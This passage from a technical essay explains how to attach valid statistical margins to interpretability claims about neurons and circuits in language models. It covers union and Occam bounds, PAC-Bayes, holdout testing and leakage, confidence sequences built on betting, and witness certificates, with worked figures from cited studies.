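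*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) describes the ideal decoder as an expert referee who fell asleep when the test data was created, and so knows everything discovered before then but nothing discovered since. In the paper's example, the referee would understand the instruction "Train with momentum 0.9", because the technique is older than the test data. The referee would not understand "Use Batch Normalization", which came later and may have become popular because it did well on the test data.

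The same standard rules out labels that use terms coined during the study. If a team names a pattern "type-B quotation" after examining the sample and then uses that name to label a neuron, the judge needs the definition, which counts towards the label's length. A language-model judge also shouldn't have seen the evaluation inputs together with the neuron's activations, for instance in a public database of earlier results. Bertran and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that have memorised evaluation data, and suggest using data collected after the model's training ended.

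### Giving likely explanations more weight

Counting every string equally makes the margin wider than it needs to be. Almost all sequences of 32 tokens are gibberish that no researcher or language model would offer as a label, but each one widens the margin as much as a sensible label does.

The union bound doesn't require equal shares. We can give each explanation e a weight p(e), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and let its score be misleading with probability at most p(e) × δ. These probabilities still add up to at most δ. The margin for explanation e becomes

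√( ( ln(1/p(e)) + ln(2/δ) ) / 2n ).

Equal weights of 1/k give the earlier formula. With unequal weights, the margin is narrower for explanations we considered likely in advance and wider for unlikely ones. Researchers often call this an Occam bound, because a common choice gives simpler explanations more weight.

Weights let us bound circuits without fixing their size in advance. We can give each size from 1 to 144 heads a total weight of 1/144, divided equally among the circuits of that size. With 2,000 prompts, the margin is then 7.4 points for a three-head circuit and 10.4 points for a 10-head circuit. If every subset had equal weight, the margin would be 16.1 points for both.

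For labels, the weights can come from a language model, since it already assigns a probability to every string of text. Arora and Zhang use rough figures for the information in English of one bit per character or ten bits per word. At one bit per character, the negative log of a 130-character label's probability is 130 × ln 2, or about 90. This replaces the 357 used for any string of up to 32 tokens, and with 5,000 inputs it reduces the margin from 19 points to 9.7. These rates are averages, and an odd label can have a much lower probability, which widens the margin. A strict bound must use the probability that a particular saved language model assigns to the actual label.

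Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, tested this idea on a similar problem. They classified images with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, by comparing each image with one short text per class. The texts play much the same role as neuron labels, because a fixed model turns them into predictions. On ImageNet, hand-written texts had an error of 24.3% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. Weighting all texts equally gave an error bound of 44.8%, and using weights from a language model lowered it to 31.9%.

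The bound is valid only if CLIP's image encoder wasn't trained on the images used to choose the texts. Akinwande and colleagues could not check this because CLIP's developers haven't disclosed its training data.

Their bound belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes, which extends the weighting to a random choice among explanations. Let P be the weights set in advance and Q the probabilities with which we pick an explanation after seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true score under Q is at least the average observed score minus

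√( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2 ) / (2n − 1) ).

If Q puts all its probability on one explanation e, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/p(e)). If Q is uniform over eight paraphrases that each have weight p(e) under P, the divergence is smaller by ln 8, about 2.1. The guarantee then covers the paraphrases' average score, and any one of them could be worse than that average.

We must fix the weights before seeing the evaluation data. Otherwise we could see which label scores best, then give it a weight of 1 and every other label 0. The formula would return the narrow margin for a single label, which is the mistake the union bound was meant to correct. Asking a language model for the label's probability after showing it the search results is the same mistake, but it is harder to spot.

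Within that limit, well-chosen weights can tighten the bound. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) bounds the error of prompts that ask a language model to detect hate speech. For the prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?", the term ln(1/p) fell from 39.6 to 26.9 when the model that supplied the weights was first given a sentence describing the task. For neuron labels, we could similarly begin with "The following phrase describes what makes a neuron fire", as long as we save that wording beforehand.

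The same experiment shows that a long, heavily tuned explanation can do worse on new data. A search for accuracy alone produced a prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics and had an error of 8.7% on the search data. A search that also took the bound into account produced "Is this hate speech?", with an error of 13.1%. The bound's penalty was 83.3 for the longer prompt and 17.4 for the shorter one. On test data, the longer prompt had the higher error, 14.1% against 11.2%. This is only one task, and the bounds were loose, with an upper limit of 46.8% on the error even for the shorter prompt.

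Madras and colleagues also consider learning the weights from data, which is legitimate if the data is separate from the evaluation sample or the bound accounts for the overlap. For example, one could train a language model on labels from earlier studies that used other texts, and use its probabilities as weights. Akinwande and colleagues repeat a criticism by Lotfi and colleagues that many bounds of this type are tight because of the held-out data. The criticism matters to someone who wants to explain why prompts generalise, but not to someone who only needs a valid margin.

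### Explanations with continuous settings

Some explanations contain numbers that can take any value, such as a direction in a network's activation space. Counting only the values that a computer can store makes the number of candidates finite, but the resulting bound is usually loose. A direction made of 768 numbers with 16 bits each is one of 2¹²²⁸⁸ candidates, which gives a margin of 65 points with 10,000 inputs.

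Another measure of a class's size in learning theory is *Rademacher complexity*. Each input in the sample is assigned +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and the complexity is how well the best-fitting candidate's outputs line up with these random signs, averaged over many rounds of tosses. A class that can fit random signs well can also fit chance patterns in the sample. Adding a near-copy of an existing candidate barely increases the complexity, because it barely improves the best fit.

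*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to bound the error of local surrogates, which are simple functions, often linear, that each approximate the target model near one input. Some methods build a surrogate for every input by reweighting the same finite dataset, so the surrogates can overfit it. Methods that sample new points around each input avoid this problem because they can query the model as often as needed.

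To score a set of surrogates, they draw an input from the population, choose a point near it, and measure the squared difference between the target model's output on the input and the prediction of that point's surrogate. Their Theorem 2 bounds the average of this error on new inputs by the average on the m inputs in the sample, plus a term proportional to ρ × R × ln m. R is the Rademacher complexity of the simple functions and typically shrinks as 1/√m. ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if all inputs share one neighbourhood, which amounts to fitting a single surrogate, and √m if no neighbourhoods overlap, which cancels the 1/√m decrease in R.

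The theorem requires the target model and the neighbourhoods to come from separate data. It guarantees only the average quality of the surrogates, so any one of them may be bad. For images and other high-dimensional inputs, practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap, and the bound becomes trivial. On several small tabular datasets, Li and colleagues found neighbourhood widths at which ρ grew only as about m^0.2 without a sharp rise in error. The extra term then shrinks roughly as m^−0.3, so quadrupling the data reduces it by about a third instead of a half.

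Another difficulty is that the candidate class may depend on the sample. A language model might read the neuron's top activations, propose 20 labels and score only those. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* that standard bounds assume a class fixed before the sample is drawn. The simplest solution is to combine the classes that every possible sample would have produced. For labels, this can be done by including every label up to a maximum length in a fixed language. Foster and colleagues warn that the combined class is often too rich for a useful bound. One of their alternatives combines only the classes that could arise from subsets of a somewhat larger sample containing the real one.

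They also prove bounds for classes that barely change when one input changes. A class is β-stable if replacing any one input gives a new class in which each original candidate has a counterpart whose error differs by at most β on every possible input. In one version of their bound, the sampling term is (1 + 2βm) times the usual one. This factor is 3 when β is 1/m, and 201 when β is 0.01 and m is 10,000.

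This could help with explanations whose predictions vary smoothly, such as a regularised linear approximation. It does little for yes-or-no labels, where the error on an input is either 0 or 1. If two labels disagree on even one possible input, their errors on that input differ by 1, so β must be 1 unless the new class contains an exact equivalent of every old label. We can't rely on that, because a language model that is shown one different example may well propose a slightly different label.

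## Testing the chosen explanation once on data kept back

Counting candidates is hard when a language model makes up labels during the search, and the resulting margin can be too wide to use. We don't need to count them if we keep a *holdout*, which is data that the search never uses. We can search other data in any way we like, then use the holdout to score only the explanation that the search returns.

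### The procedure

1. Split the data by independent unit. If several excerpts come from one document, or several X-rays from one patient, keep them all on the same side.
2. Search freely on one part. Try any number of explanations, rewrite them, change the score or the ablation method, and look at every result.
3. Freeze the explanation, together with the judge, the score, the threshold and the number of held-out inputs. Save all of this in a dated file.
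4. Score the frozen explanation on the holdout once. Don't stop early because the running score looks good, since that needs a different bound.
5. Report the score and its interval, whether or not the explanation passed.

The right unit for splitting the data depends on the claim being tested. Chen trained a small model to predict, from a feature's label, which tokens the feature fires on. To test the model on new features, Chen split the data by feature, with 360 for training, 40 for deciding when to stop training and 100 for the test. Splitting by text excerpt would have put the same features in both the training and test sets.

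Arithmetic questions raise a similar problem. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), puts each pair of numbers into six question templates. A random split of such questions could put "What is 13 plus 25?" on one side and "13 + 25 =" on the other, so it is safer to split by pair of numbers than by question.

Two checks are worth doing before step 4. Chen repeatedly divided the texts for each feature into random halves and counted how often the two halves favoured different explanations. Doing this on the search part can show whether the leading explanation is clearly ahead, without using any of the holdout. Running the complete scoring code on search data also helps to catch bugs early. Someone who finds a bug only after seeing the held-out score might let the wish for a better score affect how they fix it.

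### Why the search no longer matters

Let S be everything the search used, including its data, its failed attempts and any random choices. Once S is settled, the search returns one definite explanation. The n held-out inputs are independent of S, so they are independent of that explanation too, and Hoeffding's inequality applies as it would to a label written down in advance:

P( |observed score − true score| > t, given S ) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

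This holds for every S, so it also holds on average over all S. Neither the number of candidates nor any property of the search appears in it.

Testing on the holdout also shows when an explanation fits only the search data, like the label that lists exactly the inputs on which the neuron fired.

A valid holdout score for the chosen explanation doesn't show that it was the best candidate. A better explanation may have scored lower on the search data by chance, and the holdout can't reveal this because only the chosen explanation is scored on it.

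### What the split costs

Using the same 2,000 prompts to search and score gave a margin of 9.7 points for a circuit of any 10 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. If we search on those prompts and score on 2,000 fresh ones, the margin falls to 3.0 points. If we can't get more prompts, we can search on 1,000 and score on the other 1,000, which gives a margin of 4.3 points.

Holding back half the data doesn't always narrow the margin. The union bound over k candidates on all n inputs gives the same margin as a single test on n/2 inputs when k is 2/δ, which is 40 at the 5% level. With a fixed list of fewer than 40 labels, it is better to score them all on the full sample and apply the union bound. Choi and colleagues' 25 labels per neuron would fall in this range. With more than 40 candidates, the split gives the narrower margin, and its advantage grows with the length of the list.

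A compromise is to score 20 candidate circuits on the held-out 1,000 prompts and pick the best. The union bound then has to cover only those 20, so the margin is 5.8 points, which is 1.5 points wider than for a single circuit. This helps when the leading circuits score too closely on the search data to tell which is best. All 20 must be final before anyone scores the first on the held-out prompts.

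The table gives the number of held-out inputs needed for a given margin at 95% confidence.

| Margin (points) | One explanation | Best of 20 finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 185 | 335 |
| 5 | 738 | 1,337 |
| 3 | 2,050 | 3,714 |
| 2 | 4,612 | 8,356 |
| 1 | 18,445 | 33,423 |

These sizes can be too small when the aim is to pass a threshold. If a circuit's true recovery is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.90, a margin of exactly 5 points would let it pass only about half the time, since its observed score is about as likely to fall below 0.95 as above it. To keep the chance of a false claim at 5% and still pass with at least 90% probability, we need

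n = ( √ln(1/0.05) + √ln(1/0.10) )² / 2g²,

where g is the gap between the true score and the threshold. For a gap of 5 points this gives about 2,110 prompts, and for 2 points about 13,200. We don't know the true score in advance, but the search part gives a rough (and usually flattering) estimate. It is worth being cautious here, because a good explanation that fails on too small a holdout has used up its one test.

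### Rare failures

Hoeffding's margin is too coarse for claims that an explanation almost never fails, and a simpler rule gives a much tighter bound. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). When p is 3/n, this bound is e^(−3), or just under 5%. So if n trials produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

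Suppose a prompt counts as a failure when the circuit's recovery is below 0.8, and none of 2,000 held-out prompts fail. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is then at most about 3/n, or 0.15%, where n is the number of prompts. Hoeffding's one-sided bound gives a looser limit of 2.7%. With one failure the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two to about 6.3/n. We can't drop a prompt because it failed and then use the 3/n limit.

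By the same rule, we need 3,000 prompts without a failure to bound the failure rate at one in a thousand, and three million to bound it at one in a million. The bound covers only the population we sampled from. A deliberate search for failures, for instance by asking a language model to write difficult prompts, belongs in the search part. It can find failures that random sampling would miss, but we can't use the number it finds to estimate how common they are.

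### Leaks

A leak is any way that the held-out inputs influence the explanation. The formula gives the same margin whether or not there is a leak, so we have to look for leaks in other ways.

Shared prompt templates are a common cause of leakage. A circuit might work only because the second name is always the fourth word in the sentence, and held-out prompts that use the same templates can't expose this. Its score would stay high on new names in old templates but drop on new templates. Sharing templates isn't a leak if the claim is limited to a saved list of templates, as the three-head claim above is. But a claim about new templates requires holding out whole templates, and n is then the number of those templates.

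Near-duplicates cause a similar problem in natural data, where people copy text between websites and photographers take several shots of one scene. We can check for this by finding each held-out input's closest match in the search part. If the explanation does much better on inputs with a close match than on those without, near-duplicates are probably inflating the result. Keeping each group of near-duplicates on the same side of the split prevents this.

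Held-out text can also leak through the training data of a *sparse autoencoder*, as we saw with the target model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers often label these features instead of neurons. If the autoencoder was trained on the held-out text, its features may fit that text unusually well. A lower score on text written after training ended would suggest a leak, although newer text may also differ in topic and style.

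The training data of the model that writes the labels may have included the held-out examples. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) notes that OpenAI's neuron descriptions are on a public website, which may be in the training data of later language models. One check is to give the labelling model only the neuron's layer and number. If it still writes a good label, its training data included information about the neuron. In that case, text that has never been public makes a safer holdout.

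Finally, held-out data can leak into an explanation when a researcher revises it after the test and then tests it again on the same data. For example, a label fails, and the researcher reads the held-out sentences it got wrong, adds "except in quotations" and scores it again on the same sentences. The new label has been fitted to the holdout. Readers can't detect this from the second score, only from a dated record of every scoring run. The simple remedy is to use a new holdout, though strict limits on what the researcher learns from each test can make some reuse safe.

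### Where fresh inputs come from

For generated tasks, a new holdout requires little more than computing time. The IOI claim above covers 297,000 different prompts, so after a failed test we can draw another 2,000 and start again. We therefore rarely need to split a small dataset or reuse an old one, except when a task has so few possible questions that new draws keep repeating old ones.

Testing is much harder when the event is rare in natural data. Estimating how often a neuron fires on documents about a particular disease, to within 5 percentage points, takes 738 such documents. If one document in 10,000 mentions the disease, we have to search about 7.4 million to find them. Asking a language model to write 738 examples is much easier, but the score then describes invented documents, which may mention the disease more plainly than real ones do. A keyword search also changes the population,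 because it misses documents that describe the disease without naming it.

### Held-out scores for neuron descriptions

OpenAI's 2023 method, an early form of automated labelling, tested each description of a neuron on text excerpts that had not been used to write it. GPT-4 used the description to predict the neuron's activations on these excerpts, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do very badly on text from a different distribution, since they only describe a correlation.

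*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) soon retested the descriptions, treating each as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the descriptions scored most confidently had high error rates. The retest used a stricter criterion and different texts, so it doesn't show that the original holdout leaked.

The test result therefore depends heavily on which texts are held out. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it looks perfect if every held-out text activates the feature, so the holdout also needs texts with "stop" in other contexts. The description "stop after don't" is too narrow, which only texts with "won't stop" can reveal.

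*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a more recent version of the method. For one of its scores, called detection, a language model reads a feature's description and twenty texts, the ten that activate the feature most strongly and ten random ones, and judges which texts activate the feature. This is a holdout test only if the top ten come from text that the model writing the description couldn't use. The score is an AUROC. By Yan and colleagues' formula, ten texts of each kind count as only five effective inputs, so the margin would be 0.61 even for a single label and a random draw of activating texts. A score for one feature therefore guarantees almost nothing, though averages over many features can still be informative.

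Larger holdouts are feasible. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) scored descriptions of all 2,048 neurons in one layer of a standard image classifier on a full test split of 10,000 inputs. The score was again a correlation, so Hoeffding's bound doesn't apply, but chance affects the score much less with a sample that large.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no widely enforced standard for auditing experiments. Their recommendations include testing on held-out distributions, using random or complete samples instead of chosen examples, and reporting the cases that fail.

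### A benchmark with a hidden test set

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues comes closest to enforcing the procedure. It provides training data for finding explanations, validation data for tuning and a public test set for quick trials. The organisers keep a private test set and score the circuits that researchers upload, or their claims about where a network stores some quantity. For IOI, the four sets share no templates, names or objects, which removes the template leak.

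The benchmark lists 43 IOI templates. Even if one test set contained all of them, and they were drawn at random from the sentences we care about, the margin for a claim about new templates would be 21 points. The 1,000 private prompts give a narrow margin only for sentences built from the private set's own templates and names.

Some of the private sets are also small. The one for simple multiple-choice questions has 50 items. For claims about where a network stores a quantity, the score is the share of interchange interventions with the predicted result, so Hoeffding's bound applies and gives a margin of 19 points. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which covers a competition built on the benchmark, reports 86% for an existing method and 90% for a new one on one such quantity. With this bound, 50 questions are too few to show which method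 is better when the gap is that small. The paper also reports the best layer's score next to the average over layers. If researchers use the test questions to choose the layer, the margin has to cover every layer, and for the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B it is 27 points.

For circuits, the benchmark scores a method at many circuit sizes and averages how much of the model's behaviour the circuits recover. This average has no fixed range, so Hoeffding's bound doesn't apply, but we can still compare the public and private results, which are mostly close. On IOI with GPT-2 Small, one of the strongest methods scored 1.85 on the public set and 1.89 on the private one. On the hardest set of science questions, however, four methods scored between 0.63 and 0.98 on the public set but between 0.26 and 0.31 on the private one, while random circuits scored 0.25 on both. The cause is unclear, but overfitting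 is unlikely, because the benchmark provides separate training questions for finding circuits and the same methods' scores on a second measure barely changed.

Arad and colleagues state that all their results come from the private sets. However, the circuit scores they list for existing methods match the public-set figures from Mueller and colleagues, so they seem to compare private-set scores for new methods with public-set scores for existing ones. The main IOI result for GPT-2 Small still holds, because the best new method scored 2.43, while the best existing one scored 2.30 on the public set and 2.39 on the private set.

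### Tests of six published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six existing circuits. Two belong to small networks that a compiler built from known programs, so the correct circuit is known. Researchers had found the other four in trained networks: the IOI circuit, a circuit that completes a range of years, an "induction" circuit that continues repeated text, and a "docstring" circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

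The equivalence test counts the inputs on which the circuit does the task better than the full model. If the two are equally good, the circuit should do better on about half of the inputs. It fails if the data rule out a true share between 40% and 60%. All four circuits from trained networks failed. They did better than the model on 3% of inputs for induction, 7% for year ranges, 10% for docstrings and 24% for IOI.

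For the independence test, Shi and colleagues removed the circuit and checked whether the rest of the network still did better on the inputs where the full model did better. They measured the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffled one set many times to see how much dependence would arise by chance. The induction circuit passed with a p-value of 0.67, while the other three circuits failed with p-values of 0.01 or less.

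The minimality test checks for unnecessary connections. It compares the effect of removing each connection in the circuit with the effect of removing one from a random path added to the circuit, which should be irrelevant. The induction circuit passed. The IOI and year-range circuits failed, and removing about 20% and 50% of their connections made little difference to how well they matched the model. The main text reports that the docstring circuit passed, but an appendix reports that it didn't. The two compiled circuits passed all three tests.

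The paper does not describe any held-out data. The induction circuit and the 40 text sequences used to test it come from the same earlier study. The IOI and docstring prompts come from datasets made by the researchers who found those circuits, and the year-range prompts follow the format used in the study that first described the year-range circuit. All the circuits except the compiled ones were found by search.

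Because of this overlap, the induction circuit's two passes are weaker evidence than a failure would be. A circuit usually looks best on the data that produced it, so one that fails there would probably fail on new prompts as well. A circuit also passes these tests whenever the data don't prove it wrong, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. With 40 inputs this could happen often. A circuit that beat the model on only 30% of inputs would still pass the equivalence test about seven times in ten.

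A holdout test can require evidence that the circuit is equivalent to the model instead of assuming it. We would freeze the circuit, draw new prompts and call it equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for its share of wins against the model lies between 40% and 60%. By Hoeffding's bound, a circuit that wins exactly half the time has at least a 90% chance of passing with about 670 prompts. For IOI or year ranges, a script can generate that many in seconds.

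## Testing on newly drawn inputs while the search continues

In a holdout test, we must fix the number of inputs in advance, but the number we need depends on the unknown distance between the true score and the threshold. When we can generate new prompts with a script, it is more convenient to keep drawing them until it is clear whether the score is above the threshold, and to look for failures and try better explanations along the way. That requires bounds that hold however we decide when to stop.

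### Why repeated checks break an ordinary interval

A 95% interval computed once, at a sample size fixed in advance, misses the true score at most 5% of the time. Suppose we instead compute it after every 100 prompts and stop as soon as the whole interval lies above the threshold. Each check is another chance for a lucky run of prompts to lift the interval above the threshold. If each interval misses 5% of the time on its own, ten equally spaced checks will include at least one miss about 19% of the time. The rate would be higher if successive checks didn't share much of their data.

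Hoeffding's interval is wider than necessary, so more checks are needed before it excludes the true score. But its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the largest swings of the average shrink slightly more slowly, in proportion to √(ln ln n / n). Unless every test gives the same score, someone who keeps drawing inputs and checking the interval will eventually find that it excludes the true score.

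A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, constructed so that the probability that they all contain the true score is at least 1 − δ. The guarantee therefore covers the interval at which we stop, whatever our reason for stopping. Asiaee builds such sequences for interpretability tests in two ways.

### Spreading the error probability over time

The simpler way is a union bound over sample sizes instead of explanations. We allow the interval after n tests to be wrong with probability 6δ/(π²n²). These probabilities add up to δ over all n, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Putting them into Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of

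√( ln(π²n²/3δ) / 2n ).

After 2,000 tests with δ = 0.05, the margin is 7.0 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for a sample size fixed in advance. To assert that a circuit's recovery is at least 0.90, we keep testing until the observed average minus the current margin reaches 0.90. This takes 889 tests even if every test gives a perfect score.

Much of the extra margin is there to cover checks that nobody would make, since the bound allows for one after every test, however many tests we run. If we plan only 20 checks, one after every 100 tests up to 2,000, we can give each an equal share of δ. The margin at the last check is then 4.1 points, but the guarantee doesn't cover any checks after that.

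### Betting against wrong scores

The other construction imagines a gambler who tries to show that the true score is not some value m. The gambler starts with a capital of 1. Before test t, they choose a bet λₜ using only earlier results, and the test's score Yₜ then multiplies their capital by 1 + λₜ(Yₜ − m). After n tests the capital is

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)).

A positive λ is a bet that scores will average more than m, and a negative λ is a bet that they will average less. If m is the true score, Yₜ − m is zero on average, so no betting strategy can raise the expected capital above 1.

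By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital in such a game ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, take δ = 1/20 and suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. Stopping early can't make a fair game profitable, so the expected capital is still at most 1. Capital is never negative, so if it reached 20 with probability greater than 1/20, its expected value would exceed 1. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes the result as the whole-sequence counterpart of Markov's inequality, which we used to prove Hoeffding's bound.

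We run one game for every possible m on the same test results, and discard each m whose game has reached 1/δ. The remaining values form the confidence set. This set excludes the true score only if the game for the true score reaches 1/δ, which happens with probability at most δ. The other games don't add to this probability, because discarding a wrong value is not an error.

Suppose m is 0.90 and λ is ½, the largest bet Asiaee allows. A score of 1 multiplies the capital by 1.05 and a score of 0 multiplies it by 0.55, so one complete failure cancels about 12 successes. With no failures, the capital passes 20 after 62 tests. Asiaee ran a control in which nothing was removed from the network, so every test succeeded. Betting took 64 tests to establish a score of at least 0.90, while the Hoeffding sequence took 889.

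A larger bet would be faster but riskier. With λ = 1/0.9, a perfect run reaches 20 in 29 tests, but a single score of 0 leaves the gambler with nothing. A good strategy adapts its bets to the scores so far. For yes-or-no scores, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses a strategy that bets as if the chance of success were the share of successes so far, after adding half a success and half a failure to the counts. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), Waudby-Smith and Ramdas split the capital between two gamblers, one betting that the true score is above m and the other that it is below.

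The bets also make these intervals narrower when scores vary little. If nearly every prompt gives a recovery close to 0.97, a gambler can bet heavily against a mean of 0.95 with little risk of a large loss. Hoeffding's margin, by contrast, would be the same even if half the recoveries were 0 and half were 1.

### What it costs to certify a circuit

Asiaee applied both sequences to the IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small. The table gives the number of tests needed to establish, with 95% confidence, that a circuit's average recovery is at least 0.90 or 0.95.

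| Circuit | Estimated recovery | 0.90, betting | 0.90, Hoeffding | 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | over 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | over 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 9 heads | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 11 heads | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

The Hoeffding sequence could not establish 0.95 for any of the circuits within 2,000 tests. For the 13-head circuit, it would need about 25,000 tests if the average stayed at 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the Hoeffding margin was 7.0 points and the betting margin was about 0.5. Asiaee counts each test as one forward pass (one run of the model), although computing the recovery score also requires the clean and corrupted runs.

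The number of tests needed before stopping can vary a lot between runs. For one simplified digit network with a fidelity of about 0.92, Asiaee reports that it took 4,725 tests to establish that its fidelity was at least 0.90 in one experiment, and a median of 1,217 over five runs in another. The average at stopping also tends to be slightly too high, because we stop sooner when a run is lucky, so reporting the interval is better than reporting the average alone.

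Betting also narrows the margin of error in comparisons. Asiaee ran two simplified digit networks on the same tests and estimated the difference between their scores at 3.3 points. The Hoeffding margin was 6.7 points, so the networks might have been equally good. The betting margin was 1.6 points, which was small enough to rule that out.

To check the guarantee, Asiaee repeated an experiment on the digit network 500 times for each of three sampling schemes and three confidence levels. Across all the settings, the betting intervals contained the true score in 93.0% to 100% of runs, and the lowest figure came from 90% intervals. In the harshest scheme, the program checked the interval after every 10 tests and stopped once the interval excluded a value named in advance. Under that scheme, the 95% intervals contained the true score in 96.6% of runs and the 99% intervals in 99.2%. Each run had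 at most 2,000 tests, so for longer monitoring we rely on the proof.

### Looking for failures without changing the claim

After a few tests fail, we naturally try more like them, and a plain average of the results then describes the tests we chose rather than the population in the claim. Suppose an explanation fails on every intervention of a kind that makes up 2% of the population and succeeds on all the others. Its true score is 0.98. If we draw half of our interventions from the population and half from the failing kind alone, about 51% of our tests will fail, and the observed score will be about 0.49.

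Importance weighting corrects for this. We multiply each score by

w = (probability of the intervention in the population) / (probability with which we drew it).

In the example, each failing intervention has a weight of 0.02/0.51, or about 0.04, and each of the others has a weight of 0.98/0.49, or 2. The weighted average is 0.49 × 2 × 1 + 0.51 × 0.04 × 0 = 0.98, the true score.

The expected weighted score is a sum over interventions of (chance of drawing it) × (population probability / chance of drawing it) × (score). The chance of drawing it cancels, which leaves the population average. This holds at every step, even if earlier failures determined how we chose the next test. The betting argument doesn't need the tests to be independent. It only needs each score to have the right mean given all the earlier ones, as *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence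 Sequences* (2026) states.

We must set the drawing probabilities before seeing the next score, and every intervention in the population must keep some chance of being drawn. Asiaee meets the second requirement by drawing a fixed share of interventions from the original population. If that share is 70%, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

Failure-directed sampling did not make the tests faster in Asiaee's experiments. One task was to show that a simplified network's fidelity was below 0.70 when it was about 0.55. Ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 tests over five runs, and a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed 118. Another task was to show that a fidelity of about 0.92 was at least 0.90. The median was 1,217 tests for ordinary sampling and 3,800 for the sampler that learned from failures. Five runs per method is very few, though, and the sampler that learned from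 failures was faster than ordinary sampling in three of the five runs of the first task.

Failure-directed sampling makes it slower to certify a good explanation, partly because weighted scores can exceed 1, so we have to divide them by the largest possible weight before betting. Asiaee's test tracks the rate of disagreement and has to show that it is at most 0.10. If only 30% of draws come from the original population, the largest weight is 3.33, and dividing by it lowers the limit to 0.03. A test with no disagreement then multiplies the capital by at most 1.015 instead of 1.05, so even a run with no disagreements takes 202 tests instead of 62. In Asiaee's experiment, the median number of tests rose from 64 to 255. It therefore seems best to use failure-directed sampling to find examples worth studying, and ordinary sampling to establish a high score.

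### Claims about a whole search

Studying failures usually suggests a revision, such as adding a head to the circuit. A confidence sequence covers one frozen explanation, so each revised circuit needs a new sequence on inputs drawn after the revision, and each sequence adds its own chance of error.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) address this by testing claims about everything a search could return. Their circuits are sets of attention heads, and each test is an interchange intervention between two prompts that call for different answers. For IOI, the prompts differ only in which of the two names appears twice. The model runs on the first prompt, but with the chosen heads' outputs replaced by those they produce at the end of the second prompt. The test succeeds if the model then prefers the second prompt's answer.

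A complete statement about a circuit's size makes two claims: that some set of at most k heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, and that no smaller set does. The first claim is *existential*, so finding one such set, which we call a witness, is enough to prove it. The second is *universal*, so proving it requires showing that every smaller set succeeds at most 90% of the time.

Using GPT-2 Small and five models of the same design trained from different random seeds, He and colleagues measured how often researchers would reach a false conclusion by relying on observed scores alone. For each model, they computed the exact success rate of every subset of 14 influential heads over 2,048 pairs of prompts. They then set a threshold half a point above the best set of the relevant size, so the existential claim that some set of that size exceeded the threshold was false. Scoring all candidates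 on the same 100 prompts and looking for one above the threshold supported the false claim 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the rate was 16%.

This can happen even when a single circuit is tested without a search. With 2,000 prompts, an observed success rate near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a score with no margin can't establish a half-point difference.

### One witness is enough

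A certificate is a rule that asserts a claim with at most a stated probability of error, whatever the truth is. To test the existential claim that at least one of the K candidate sets has a success rate above the threshold, we can assign each set a gambler who bets that its rate is above the threshold, then average the gamblers' capital. If no set is above the threshold, no gambler can expect to gain, so the expected average never rises above its starting value of 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the average ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%.

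He and colleagues call this a *witness certificate*. The average reaches 20 if one gambler's capital reaches 20K, even if all the others lose everything. A good candidate's capital grows exponentially, so the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of K.

The gamblers don't know how far above the threshold a set's success rate might be, so each splits their capital among several bets. If the threshold is 0.90, each gambler bets one part as if the success rate were 0.95, another as if it were 0.925, another as if it were 0.9125, and so on.

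Multiplying the capitals is also valid, but every losing candidate then lowers the product. On the same tests, the product needed 5 to 143 times as many interventions as the average in the six language models. A union bound over separate betting-type sequences needed 0.7 to 1.5 times as many as the average. The large saving therefore comes from requiring only one witness, and a researcher who prefers the union bound loses little.

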